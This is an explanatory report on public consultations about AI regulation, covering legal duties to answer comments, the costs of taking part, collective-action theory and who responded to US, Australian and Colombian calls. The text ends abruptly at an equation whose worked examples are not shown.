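# Public participation in AI policy: what it costs people to give feedback to regulators, and who can afford it

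## What is a public consultation on AI rules, and what does a person have to do to answer one?

In a public consultation, a government or regulator formally invites people to comment on a policy before officials settle it. Governments that write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) hold many consultations. From July to September 2026, the Canadian government asked for views on topics including how to detect AI-generated content and how to track serious incidents (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada*, 2026). In August, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and invited responses. Such consultations are usually open calls, meaning that anyone may answer and respondents select themselves.

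### Why governments ask

One reason to consult the public is that officials often start work on a rule with incomplete knowledge and unexamined biases, and comments can correct both. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) attributes this point to the legal scholar Jonathan Weinberg. With AI, the gap in knowledge is wide. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025), which compares AI consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia, points out that officials tend to fill it by turning to academics and business leaders who have built AI or invested in it. But a nurse who works with a diagnostic system may know things about it that its developer does not.

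Governments also consult to give their rules legitimacy. A rule usually leaves some people worse off, and they are more likely to accept it if they had a chance to be heard and got an explanation.

Protection against capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, is the weakest of the usual reasons for consulting the public. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, advises governments to consult widely on new technology so that "vocal vested interests do not dominate the process", as quoted by Aaronson and Moreno. But those interests can answer an open call too. Weinberg concluded that even during the comment period officials listen most closely to industry and other practised participants, and Levin cites a worry that well-funded groups can flood an agency with comments for strategic advantage. Companies also reach officials in other ways. The campaign group Corporate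 Europe Observatory looked at the 13 European commissioners who introduced packages of deregulation in 2025 and found that all of them had met overwhelmingly with business groups, according to Civic Space Watch's *EU*. So a consultation guards against capture only if people outside the industry answer it and officials can use what they send.

### How much influence is on offer

Practitioners often describe the public's role with a five-level scale from the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), a professional body. The public's influence increases down the table.

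| Level | What the organisers set out to do | What they promise the public |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Give people balanced information | To keep them informed |
| Consult | Get feedback on an analysis, on options or on a decision | To listen, and to tell people how their input influenced the decision |
| Involve | Work with people throughout the process | To reflect their concerns in the options, and to tell them how the input counted |
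| Collaborate | Share each part of the decision, including the search for options | To build their advice into the decision as far as possible |
| Empower | Leave the final decision to the public | To carry out what the public decides |

Most AI consultations are at "consult", the second-lowest level of the scale. Citizens' panels, whose members are chosen by lottery, are meant to reach a higher level. Aaronson and Moreno added two intermediate steps to the scale, "acknowledge" and "responsive", and judged that the three governments they studied had acknowledged the comments without being responsive to them. "Consult" includes a promise to report back on what the input changed, so a government that collects comments and never reports back falls short of even that level. Whether it may lawfully do so depends on the form of consultation it chose.

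### Forms of consultation, and what the law requires

US federal agencies have the most obligations to commenters when they make binding regulations. They follow a procedure called notice and comment, which dates from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Section 553 of the act, reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, requires the agency to publish a notice that gives its legal authority and the terms or subject of the proposed rule. The agency must then let interested people send in "written data, views, or arguments", consider them, and issue the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. Since 2023 it has also had to post a short plain-language summary of the proposal online. Agencies typically allow at least 30 days for comments and take most of them through the website Regulations.gov, according to the Congressional Research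 Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*.

The duty to answer comments comes from the courts, as Section 553 does not explicitly require it. For decades judges treated a failure to answer a serious objection as a sign that a rule was arbitrary, and in 2015 the Supreme Court said in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments". The agency publishes its response with the final rule, so a commenter has to look for it there. If the agency doesn't respond, a court can strike down the whole rule.

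Levin explains that to decide whether a comment is "significant", judges commonly ask whether it is relevant and whether the agency would have to change the rule if it accepted the point. Agencies may ignore comments that are obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long document. In two tax cases, federal appeals courts applied the test to the same comment and disagreed. A land conservancy in New York had warned the Treasury that a provision on charitable gifts might deter donors. The Eleventh Circuit held that the Treasury's reply was too cursory. The Sixth Circuit held that the Treasury owed no reply at all, because the conservancy had voiced general concerns and "left Treasury to guess" how they applied to the provision. A first-time commenter can easily fail a test that one court found a specialist organisation had failed.

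Many AI consultations in the United States fall outside this procedure. They are requests for comment (agencies also say "request for information" or "notice of inquiry"), in which an agency seeks views without having proposed a binding rule and has no general duty to answer what people say. In September 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) used one to ask which federal rules hinder AI. "OSTP will not respond to individual submissions," it wrote in the Federal Register (2025), and it received 793 comments. Some agencies report back anyway. In June 2026, leaders at the US health department publicly described what the healthcare sector had asked for in reply to their own AI request, including help with evaluating AI tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*).

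Section 553 also exempts guidance and general statements of policy from notice and comment, so regulators can announce how they interpret existing law, including how it applies to AI, without first asking for comments. Although Section 553 did not require it to, the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, took comments until 31 July 2026 on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends.

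An agency can raise the same question in consultations that carry different legal obligations. In 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, asked about state AI laws twice, in a notice of inquiry about wired networks and in a notice of proposed rulemaking about wireless ones. The legal blog Regulatory Oversight sets out the two passages, which are much alike. The privacy group EPIC (2026) objected in both proceedings, with partner organisations in December and on its own in January. If the FCC adopts a wireless rule on state AI laws, it will have to address the significant objections on file, but it has no such obligation in the inquiry. A member of the public would need to know some administrative law to see any difference between the two.

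Other governments often consult earlier, by publishing a discussion paper that describes a problem and inviting comments. Australia's industry department did this in June 2023 with a paper on responsible AI. It took submissions for two months, held roundtables and an online town hall, and published an interim response in January 2024. Canada's 2026 consultation included a discussion paper and an anonymous survey, and people could email comments instead. The Canadian department promised to review the submissions (possibly with AI tools, if many arrived) and publish a summary report titled "What We Heard". It cited no law that requires either step. Because there is no rule at this stage for a court to strike down, a respondent who hears nothing back has little to challenge.

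Article 11(3) of the Treaty on European Union requires the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to carry out "broad consultations with parties concerned". The Commission has a good deal of freedom in how it does this. It mainly uses questionnaires, which are normally open for 12 weeks, and calls for evidence, which outline its plans and invite written replies. One call for evidence, on how the EU makes its rules, ran for four weeks in January and February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches consultation on how to make EU legislation easier* (2026).

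The European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) drew on that exercise and relaxed the consultation rules. The Commission now intends to consult the public only once on each initiative, through one tool or the other. It may shorten the 12-week period by up to six weeks when it runs other consultations on the same initiative. For urgent proposals it will "in principle" use a call for evidence, and in exceptional cases the responsible commissioner can waive the usual standards. Respondents will also get an automatic message when the summary of responses appears.

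The legal scholar Alberto Alemanno, in Verfassungsblog's *Deregulating Better Regulation* (2026), doubts that all this satisfies the treaty. He thinks the call for evidence is becoming a lighter substitute for a full consultation, and that it favours well-resourced groups that can respond in any format and to any deadline. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether the treaty is satisfied. Non-binding remedies have achieved little so far. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, found in November 2025 that the Commission had consulted inadequately on several urgent proposals. The Commission conceded failures of transparency but did not change the proposals. It was still revising its detailed guidelines on consultation when EEB's *Commission reply on Better Regulation offers little reassurance to civil society* appeared, so the terms for consultation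 may still change.

### One person's path

Suppose a care worker, whose employer has brought in an AI system to monitor residents, wants to answer the OSTP request of September 2025.

A person first has to hear about the consultation. OSTP published its call in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, which most people don't follow. Next, the person has to find the right document and the separate website for responses, which has its own docket number. This step can stop people from responding. When Colombia's science ministry consulted on its AI roadmap in 2024, it left the draft out of its announcement, and one respondent said it was hard to find.

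She then has to read the OSTP notice, which spans three pages of the Federal Register and distinguishes, for instance, "regulatory mismatches" from "structural incompatibility". It ends with six questions, all about obstacles to the use of AI, and she may answer as many or as few as she likes. If she thinks the existing rules protect residents too little, she must either adapt her complaint to fit a question or ignore the questions. Other calls have more questions. A 2024 request by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another US agency, had 9 main questions and 52 sub-questions, and Aaronson and Moreno found that most respondents answered only a few.

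Agencies may also specify what an answer should contain and how to format it. OSTP asked respondents to identify the relevant rules "with specificity", citing the federal codes where applicable, and to supply copies of or links to any research that was not widely published. In its wireless proceeding, the FCC asked commenters for "legal theories" that would support its authority. For an earlier AI request, OSTP (2023) limited responses to ten pages in 11-point type or larger and told people to mark each answer with its topic number.

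The care worker has to upload her comment by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on 27 October. She must leave out anything confidential, and she must be an adult, since OSTP would not consider responses from minors. She also accepts that the government may post the whole comment online, where her employer can read it. She will not get a reply in this case. If she had commented on a proposed regulation, she could check whether the agency's explanation of the final rule mentioned her point.

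### Participation burden

Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, two American scholars of public policy, gave researchers a way to sort demands of this kind. In *Administrative Burden* (2018) they looked at what people go through when they deal with the state, for example to claim a benefit or to vote, and divided it into learning, compliance and psychological costs. The same division works for consultations. Participation burden is everything a person must spend or endure in order to take part, and it has these parts:

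- Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a consultation exists, what it is about and how to answer. The care worker pays them before she has written a word.
- Compliance costs are the time and money that go into writing and submitting an answer in the required form, citations and page limits included.
- Psychological costs are the stress, exposure or sense of futility that comes with taking part, such as the thought of an employer reading the comment, or of nobody reading it.

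The burden depends on the person as much as on the form. A trade association with a lawyer who checks the Federal Register every morning already does most of the work of learning about consultations, and nobody there risks their job by signing a submission. Governments can't always reduce the burden without losing useful information. A tick-box survey spares people the citations and the drafting, but it gives officials little of the detail they are looking for, and in a US rulemaking a ticked box would hardly count as a significant comment that the agency has to answer.

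## What does taking part cost, and why do most people stay out?

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on technology policy, asked the public about the risks and benefits of open AI models. A model is open in this sense if its developer publishes the weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model. In *Talking to a Brick Wall*, Aaronson (2025) counted 326 comments after removing duplicates, about one for every million people in the United States. NTIA asked for a great deal and the text of its call is public, so the call is a good case for working out what it takes to comment.

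### Learning costs

Alan Davidson, then NTIA's head, announced the consultation in December 2023 at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington advocacy group. It was the main subject of a speech he gave at a Washington think tank on 21 March 2024, six days before comments closed. Aaronson found no evidence of outreach beyond a few such speeches and the Federal Register notice, though she acknowledges that NTIA may have done some that left no public record.

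The most common reason people stay out of a consultation may well be that they don't hear about it. In a survey by Portsmouth City Council in England, 63% of respondents said not knowing about consultations was a barrier. The share is probably higher for a federal call for comments on model weights, since the survey was about local consultations and everyone in it had answered the council at least once.

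People who did find NTIA's notice, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), faced technical terms starting with the title. NTIA defined the main ones, but its definitions use terms that also need explaining. A dual-use foundation model, for instance, "generally uses self-supervision" and has "at least tens of billions of parameters". NTIA also asked whether 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" is a useful threshold for managing risk. Someone who reads English as a second language has to look up some of the ordinary words as well.

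The vocabulary also makes it hard for laypeople to recognise the questions they could answer. NTIA asked whether open models could reduce equity in AI systems used in housing, education or healthcare. A tenant rejected by a landlord's screening software knows something about that, but she would have to find out whether the software runs on an open model before she could give a relevant answer. An illustrator whose pictures ended up in a training set might look at the question on intellectual property and find that it is about the licences on the weights. The illustrator could have written anyway, because NTIA invited comments on matters it had not asked about. But answering a question the government hasn't asked takes some confidence, and people in Portsmouth also mentioned lack of confidence in expressing an opinion as a barrier.

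Aaronson thought the material was too unclear or too uninteresting for the broader public to give well-informed comments, and some who did reply seemed confused by the questions. According to Aaronson and Moreno, Australia's 2023 consultation had a similar fault, because its background documents were written as if readers already knew the basic ideas of AI governance and risk.

In *Mechanisms for Including Publics in Administrative Governance*, Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2025) accept that regulators of complex systems need expert language. But they criticize agencies for failing to translate it into plain language, which gives industry groups another advantage over everyone else.

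### Compliance costs

Most of the compliance cost is unpaid time, and Cohen and colleagues point out that ordinary people have many other demands on their time. The Scottish Government's *Understanding survey nonresponse behaviours* reports that lack of time is a consistent reason people give for not answering government surveys. Most surveys require much less work than a written submission on AI policy.

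An hour spent writing a response costs some people more than others. A worker who gives up a shift to write loses the wages. Someone who looks after a disabled parent may have to pay for a replacement carer, or write in twenty-minute pieces. Answering a written call is at least easier for both than attending a town hall at a fixed time. People in Portsmouth also named fixed meeting times as a barrier, along with disability and ill health.

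Formatting requirements add a smaller burden. NTIA asked commenters to number their pages and mark each answer with the number of its question, which is easy on an office computer but a nuisance on a phone. People also need internet access, and Aaronson and Moreno note that not everyone has it or can afford it. NTIA accepted comments by post, but people who were offline would have had trouble finding out about the request for comments.

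Writing a comment that officials can use takes more work than writing one they will merely accept. For *Better consultations, better evidence*, Colson and Geeson (2017) interviewed 22 people about consultations by the British medicines regulator and other departments. The civil servants they interviewed wanted reasons, specific examples, and the sources and calculations behind any data. "Analysis that cannot be verified cannot be used," Colson and Geeson warn. Companies and trade associations said they spent little of their effort on writing and most of it on collecting views from different departments or members and agreeing on a common position. People who comment as individuals don't have to coordinate in this way, but they also have no departments to ask for evidence.

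### Psychological costs

NTIA warned that it would generally post comments "without change" and that any name or address in them might become public. Of the 241 individuals who replied, 81 stayed anonymous. Aaronson could not establish their reasons. In a 2019 report she cites, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies did not clearly explain how they post comments and commenters' identities. So people may not know what will be made public about them until after they comment.

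Anonymity reduces this burden, but it also makes the comment less useful. The civil servants whom Colson and Geeson interviewed wanted to know who had written a response and in what capacity, and they liked having a contact for follow-up questions. If a care worker describes her employer's monitoring system anonymously, officials can't ask her for more detail. Some of NTIA's commenters compromised by stating only a profession, such as "artist" or "systems engineer". Australia let people ask for confidentiality, and published 447 of the 510 submissions it received.

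Colombia's science ministry asked respondents for their ethnicity, sex and disability status. A government needs this information to find out who it has missed, but people who have had bad experiences with officials may be the least willing to give it.

For people harmed by an AI system, taking part can mean describing their experience again. Australia's consultation overlapped with the report of a royal commission on Robodebt, a scheme in which the government used automated calculations to unlawfully reclaim welfare payments, often from vulnerable people. Someone who had already told the commission about a false debt may then have wondered whether to describe it again to another department in response to a discussion paper on responsible AI. The number of people this puts off is unknown. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal could also have made Australians more willing to comment.

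People also suspect that nobody will take any notice. On average across OECD countries, only 32% of people think it likely that their government would adopt opinions expressed in a consultation, according to OECD figures that Aaronson and Moreno cite. Experience doesn't seem to remove this suspicion. The LSE GV314 Group, in *Groups and the Limited Pluralism of the Set-Piece Consultation*, surveyed people who had written organisations' answers to 44 British consultations in the year to January 2010. In the survey, 56% agreed that government had usually made up its mind before it consulted anyone, and only 12% disagreed. Among first-timers, 36% agreed, compared with 63% of those who had answered more than 20 consultations, but there were only 25 first-timers and the link with experience was not statistically significant.

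### What one comment costs

NTIA's call contained 52 questions in all. (Aaronson and Moreno's figure of 52 "sub-questions" includes the main ones.) Suppose each question takes 15 minutes to answer, reading the notice and looking up its terms takes two hours, and an hour of the commenter's time is worth $30. The figures for the carer and the slower reader below are also assumptions.

| Commenter | Hours | Cost to that person |
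|---|---|---|
| Answers all 52 questions | 15 | $450 |
| Answers three questions | 2.75 | $82.50 |
| Answers three, but needs six hours for the reading | 6.75 | $202.50 |
| Answers three, and pays someone $20 an hour to look after a parent meanwhile | 2.75 | $137.50 |
| Answers all 52 as part of a salaried job | 15 | Nothing, as the employer pays |

For the many people who answered only one or two questions, most of the time goes to reading the notice. Reading takes two of the 2.75 hours needed to answer three questions, but only two of the 15 hours needed for a full answer. A plainer notice would therefore save casual commenters more time than a shorter list of questions would.

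Fifteen minutes is too little for some of the questions. For example, a specialist could spend days on the one about how to regain control of weights that are already public, what the methods cost and how reliable they are. But an AI chatbot could speed up both the reading and the drafting.

One of the few measured figures comes from the LSE survey, in which organisations spent an average of 2.06 working days on a response. At seven and a half hours a day that is about 15 hours, close to the full answer in the table. About a third of the organisations finished in under a day, and more than a quarter took over three days. They received an average of 23.4 requests a year and answered 77.5% of them, which multiplies out to about 37 working days for one person. (The group's own estimate, over nine weeks, is somewhat higher.)

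The survey is old, covers every kind of policy, and left out individuals who wrote on their own behalf. No comparable measurement seems to exist for individuals who answer AI consultations, or for the psychological burden of doing so. The claim that submitting the same comment is a greater burden for shift workers, carers and people without technical training therefore rests on reasoning and on research about other dealings with the state. *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation* (Herd, Hoynes and colleagues, 2023) presents evidence that burdens are a key source of inequality in access to public services. That makes the claim plausible for consultations but doesn't provide dollar figures.

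### Why there is no official estimate

US agencies must estimate this kind of cost for many of their forms. The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995 generally applies when an agency asks ten or more people identical questions, even if answering is voluntary. The agency must publish an estimate of the total burden and get approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office. The detailed rules, *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995) in the Code of Federal Regulations, define burden as "total time, effort, or financial resources" and include the time people spend reading instructions and searching for data. This definition comes close to covering learning and compliance costs, but it leaves out stress and exposure.

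Comments generally fall outside these rules. Under section 1320.3(h)(4), "information" does not normally include facts or opinions that people send in response to "general solicitations of comments from the public". So an agency may have to estimate how many minutes a short voluntary questionnaire takes, but it can publish a call for comments with 52 questions without estimating how long they take to answer. This probably explains why NTIA's notice gave no estimate of commenters' hours, and why nobody can look up an official total. The exemption still allows agencies to make an estimate voluntarily.

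There is a sensible case for exempting comments, since otherwise every call for them might have to wait for OMB's approval. But an agency loses the exemption if it requires commenters to supply specific information about themselves, beyond what identifies them, before it will fully consider what they wrote. This matters for research on who takes part, because a US agency would lose the exemption if it copied Colombia's questions about ethnicity and disability and made the answers compulsory.

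### Is it worth it?

Political scientists have a simple rule for explaining why people vote, and it fits consultations too. A person takes part if

p × B + D > C

where p is the chance that taking part changes the outcome, B is what the person would gain from the change, D is the satisfaction of taking part and C is the cost.

Take an illustrator who would gain $1,000 if the rules on AI went her way, and who can answer three questions for $82.50. If she gets no satisfaction from it (D is zero), she should comment only if she has at least an 8.25% chance of changing the outcome, or about 1 in 12. No reasonable person would expect that from one comment among hundreds. Now take a firm with $5 million at stake, whose staff cost $150 an hour and spend 15 hours on a full answer. The firm's cost is $2,250, so it needs a chance of only 0.045%, or about 1 in 2,200. It pays 27 times as much as the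 illustrator and still has a far easier decision. (These stakes and pay rates are also invented.)

The firm's chance of success is usually better as well. The civil servants in Colson and Geeson's study said that the most influential responses often came from trade associations, which tend to supply the most usable evidence. In the LSE survey, 43% of organisations had contacted the ministry about the matter before the formal consultation began. A firm that comments 18 times a year also doesn't have to relearn the process each time.

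The rule also suggests that burdens should deter more people from commenting on a policy than from claiming welfare. Herd and Moynihan (2025) explain in *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* that learning, compliance and psychological costs can substantially limit eligible people's access to benefits. Claimants who get through the process receive money or care, whereas a commenter stands to get only a small share of the benefit from a possible policy change, and would get that share whether or not she commented.

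The economist Mancur Olson built a general theory on that last point in the 1960s. A better rule benefits everyone it covers, including those who did nothing to bring it about, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. In a large group where each person has only a little at stake, most people do so, and the group goes unheard even if its combined stake is enormous. In a small group with concentrated interests, such as the handful of companies that develop the largest AI models, a single member may have enough at stake to do all the work itself. Aaronson draws on Olson to make a related point, that citizens save their limited time and energy for the few issues they care about most.

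### The people who comment anyway

Individuals sent about three quarters of the comments on NTIA's call, although on the strictest reading of Olson, the illustrator would never write. Many fit his theory better than their numbers suggest, because they had a direct stake as computer scientists, engineers, artists or teachers, and most limited their effort by answering very little. Very few people wrote simply as consumers, which Olson would have expected.

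Other consultations are harder to reconcile with his argument. The LSE group reports that a British consultation on an equalities bill in 2007 drew responses from 597 organisations and 3,629 private individuals. It's hard to believe that most of those individuals expected to gain enough from their own letter to justify the effort of writing it.

People may comment for the satisfaction of acting on duty or anger, or of putting their objection on the record. Organisations have similar motives. When the LSE group asked them for their main reason for responding, 32% chose raising their members' concerns and 14% chose providing facts. Groups that cited their members were more likely to think that the government had already decided (60%, against 50% of the others). Many of them took part with little hope of changing the policy, partly because a response shows members that someone is standing up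 for them.

D, the satisfaction of taking part, can explain any decision to comment. If someone comments when the cost exceeds the benefit she can expect, one can always conclude that she must have enjoyed it. To test the rule properly, a researcher would have to measure satisfaction separately from the decision to comment, or change the cost for some people at random and see who then takes part.

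The rule may also define B too narrowly. If a change in policy is worth $5 to each of a million people, a commenter who cares about all of them has as much at stake as the firm with $5 million. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the policy is worth far more than $82.50 to her. Her chance also depends partly on what she knows. According to Colson and Geeson, one response with new evidence may have more effect than a hundred that object without any. So a nurse with evidence of a diagnostic system's failures could have a much better chance than the average commenter, although she would have to spend longer documenting them.

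So Olson's argument explains fairly well why the great majority stay out, but explains less well who takes part. Those who do are likely to feel unusually strongly or to find it unusually easy to take part, so they are unlikely to be typical of the people the policy will affect.

### Silence is not lack of concern

Polling suggests that the public cares more about AI than an official might conclude from seeing 326 comments. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports on interviews with 2,140 US adults in late September 2026, drawn from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too fast. If 64% holds for all US adults, that is roughly 170 million people.

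Answering that question takes a few seconds, and a person can worry about the pace of AI without having a view on model weights. The poll also doesn't show why people stay out of consultations, though it rules out a lack of public concern as the explanation. It may hint at one reason, as 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and people who expect little of politicians have less reason to write to an agency.

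A 2023 YouGov poll that Aaronson cites comes closer to NTIA's subject. YouGov gave 1,128 people a short explanation of open models, with an argument for each side, and asked whether developers should open-source powerful ones. 47% were against, 23% were in favour and 30% said they didn't know, whereas most of the people who answered NTIA's call supported open models. The explanation mentioned biological weapons, which may have pushed some people towards "no". Still, 70% had an opinion once somebody had explained the issue and asked them.

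## Who answers AI consultations?

Individuals sent about three quarters of the comments on NTIA's call, but the mix of respondents varies a lot between consultations. Aaronson and Moreno compared that call with Australia's 2023 consultation on responsible AI and Colombia's 2024 consultation on its AI roadmap. They grouped all the respondents by how they described themselves or their organisations. They picked these countries partly because all three governments publish the comments they receive, which some governments avoid doing for privacy reasons.

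| Respondents | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 (74%) | 161 (36%) | 1 (1%) |
| Firms | 30 (9%) | 106 (24%) | 18 (25%) |
| Universities, research bodies and think tanks | 25 (8%) | 66 (15%) | 42 (58%) |
| Nonprofits and other civil society groups | 17 (5%) | 65 (15%) | 3 (4%) |
| Trade associations | 9 (3%) | 30 (7%) | No separate count |
| Government bodies and staff | 0 | 5 (1%) | 8 (11%) |
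| Other | 4 (1%) | 14 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| Total | 326 | 447 | 73 |

Australia's column leaves out the 63 submissions that the government received but did not publish. (For some Australian groups, Aaronson and Moreno give different percentages in their text than in their tables, but the ones in the text add up to more than 100%.)

Relative to its population, Australia received by far the most submissions, about 19 per million people, compared with about one per million in the United States and between one and two in Colombia. Firms and trade associations sent 136 of Australia's published submissions, compared with 39 in the United States. The difference in subject may be part of the reason. The US consultation was about model weights, which matter most to people who build or study AI, while Australia's covered responsible AI in general, which gave other industries a reason to respond. The Insurance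 Council of Australia was among those that did.

Colombia's figures aren't really comparable with the others. The science ministry's form asked people about their sector and experience rather than which organisation they represented, so Aaronson and Moreno often couldn't tell whether someone was writing for an employer. More than half of the 73 respondents (42) worked in academia. If all 42 were writing for themselves, Colombia had a larger share of individuals than Australia. Only three respondents came from civil society organisations. Respondents could tick several areas of expertise, and 79.5% ticked education, research and innovation, while 39.7% ticked ethics and governance.

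### How people heard about the calls

Colombia's consultation was open from 29 January to 6 February 2024. The ministry had finished the draft two days before the consultation opened, and the draft was hard to find. The ministry posted the call on Twitter on 1 February, when people had five days left to respond.

When Aaronson and Moreno asked what else the ministry had done to publicise the call, it listed its website and its Facebook, Instagram and Twitter accounts, and said it had also invited various state bodies. They found no press coverage, community events or partnerships with civil society groups. The people who follow a science ministry online are presumably often scientists, so it is unsurprising that most respondents were academics. The ministry had also consulted academics and industry leaders before it published the draft, so the open call mostly reached a group that had already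 had a chance to speak.

NTIA's call was open for about five weeks, and its known outreach was mostly to Washington policy groups. Aaronson concluded that the participants were generally people officials already hear from on AI.

Australia made more effort. Its consultation ran from 1 June to 4 August 2023 and included these events:

| Event | Participants |
|---|---|
| One virtual town hall | 345 |
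| Four virtual roundtables | 81 |
| Three roundtables with ministers | 64 |
| Four in-person roundtables | 59 |

That makes 549 participants, more than the number of written submissions, although anyone who went to two events would be counted twice. Aaronson and Moreno say the events ensured "a more diverse cross-section of citizens could comment". That may be right, but the government released no details of who attended, so they couldn't check whether a town hall with 345 people, for example, drew mostly nurses and pensioners or mostly consultants.

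Three cases are too few to show whether more time and more outreach brought in more people, because the countries also differed in what they asked about and in what was in the news, including Australia's Robodebt scandal. Even in Australia, Aaronson and Moreno didn't see a sustained effort to encourage broad participation.

### Ten thousand answers to the White House

From 6 February to 15 March 2025, OSTP asked for comments on what should go into the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, a statement of its priorities for AI. NITRD, the federal computing-research programme that helped run the consultation, published 10,068 responses, about 31 times as many as NTIA had received.

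*What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), by the Washington think tank IFP, counts 9,313 responses from individuals, or 93% of the total. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* reports a smaller share from individuals, 83%, for a Canadian consultation.

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compares individuals' letters to OSTP with those from academia, the private sector and other groups. It uses term counts and topic modelling, a statistical method that finds sets of words that tend to occur in the same documents. Individuals expressed strong concerns about the effects of AI on life, while the other groups were more concerned with how AI develops.

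The individuals were mostly worried about copyright. IFP found that around 95% of their submissions related to it, and many discussed the impact on artists. IAPP, a professional association for people who work in privacy, likewise reports in *AI in every home* that nearly all of the individuals raised copyright. That leaves fewer than 500 submissions from individuals that were only about something else, such as policing, schools, hospitals, welfare or their own jobs outside the arts.

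Organisations wrote about a wider range of topics than individuals did. According to IFP, academic institutions tended to write about basic science and infrastructure, industry associations about infrastructure and deregulation, and think tanks about security and export controls. The developers of the most advanced models tended to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. Advocacy organisations were the most similar to individuals, focusing on intellectual property and data as well as ethics and civil rights. One of them, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, told OSTP about people who had lost a loan, a job or a home because of AI systems, which few individuals had described.

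The results of such studies depend heavily on how researchers label the respondents. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a large language model (LLM), an AI system that reads and writes text, to sort the same 10,068 responses. They counted 16 from "Big Tech", 249 from "Small Tech" (which included venture capital firms) and 9,318 from "Civil Society", and discarded 485. By this count, civil society sent 97% of the responses they kept. But their category includes every individual, university and trade association, along with companies outside the technology sector such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. Aaronson and Moreno counted only nonprofits, charities and similar groups as civil society, and these sent 5% of the comments to NTIA. Quoting either percentage without its definition could mislead readers about how much civil society took part.

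The two analyses of the Action Plan responses also disagree about how many were substantive. IFP judged that over 90% of the individual submissions were extremely short and non-substantive, which would be more than 8,000. Carvão and colleagues told their model to discard anything unserious, off-topic or too vague, and this removed fewer than 500. The counts probably differ because IFP was looking for policy recommendations, while Carvão and colleagues kept any real opinion on AI policy. If an illustrator wrote two sentences demanding that companies pay for the pictures they train on, IFP might well have called her comment non-substantive, while Carvão and colleagues would probably have kept it.

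### Short comments and long ones

Individuals usually send most of the comments in AI consultations, but they make up a smaller share of the long ones. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments from 40 US consultations related to AI, all of which had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. They dropped 10,452 comments that were under two pages long, because earlier research suggested that such comments rarely have much substance. Individuals had sent at least 8,327 of those, or 61% of the whole collection. After the team also removed duplicates and unreadable files, 2,664 comments remained, and businesses were the largest group, with 709.

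Most of the 13,698 comments probably came from the Action Plan call, since the team downloaded part of its collection from NITRD. If the collection includes all 10,068 responses to that call, the other 39 consultations drew an average of only 93 comments each. The large number of individuals who responded in 2025 would then be an exception, and a more typical US call on AI would get so few comments that a dozen companies could make up a noticeable part of the total.

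Individuals who wrote at length still cited fewer sources than organisations. Tran and colleagues estimate that their comments contained 38% fewer citations than businesses' comments of the same length. Civil society organisations cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses, and universities 2.4 times as many. This is partly a difference in resources, because universities and many civil society groups have staff whose job includes keeping up with research. But citation counts don't measure first-hand knowledge. A nurse who describes three occasions when she saw a diagnostic system fail may cite nothing and fill less than a page, in which case Tran and colleagues would have excluded her comment.

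Some of the individual comments were not written independently. Tran and colleagues reproduce two letters, one from an animation artist and one from a small-business owner with clients in the entertainment industry. Both writers introduce themselves as "an everyday American", and the letters are almost identical apart from a few details about their work. Organised campaigns produce many letters like these, and the team left out exact and near copies.

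Climate and energy rules attract a similar mix. *Bridging the Participation Gap*, a 2023 study by the Center for Progressive Reform, covers all 52,715 comments on five such rules from the Biden administration, an average of about 10,500 per rule, which is close to the total for the Action Plan. Most of the individuals' comments were anonymous, and the overwhelming majority came from mass campaigns. The group, which campaigns for more inclusive regulation, describes a "two-tiered" system that separates sophisticated "repeat players" from individuals and small community organisations.

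Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, report that individuals' mass comments tend to contain little new information or context, while organised interests tend to submit massive documents, apparently to "pack the record" for later litigation. When companies challenge a US rule, the court generally looks at the material the agency had when it made the rule, so companies have reason to file every possible objection early. Organisations have less reason to do this for most AI calls, which don't propose a binding rule. Their submissions to AI consultations still differ in length from individuals', so preparing for court can't fully explain the gap.

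### Why many individuals are not a cross-section

A sample is representative if the people in it resemble the population in the ways that matter to the question, regardless of how many people responded. Carvão and colleagues make a common mistake when they write that the volume of responses to OSTP "offers a representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI".

A little algebra shows how far a self-selected group can drift from the population. Suppose that a share p of the population has some concern, and that these people are k times as likely to respond as everyone else. Their share of the responses, s, then satisfies

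s / (1 − s) = k × p / (1 − p)

In the individual responses to OSTP, the share that related to copyright was about 95%, so the left-hand side is 0.95 / 0.05, or 19. Many different populations could have produced that result:

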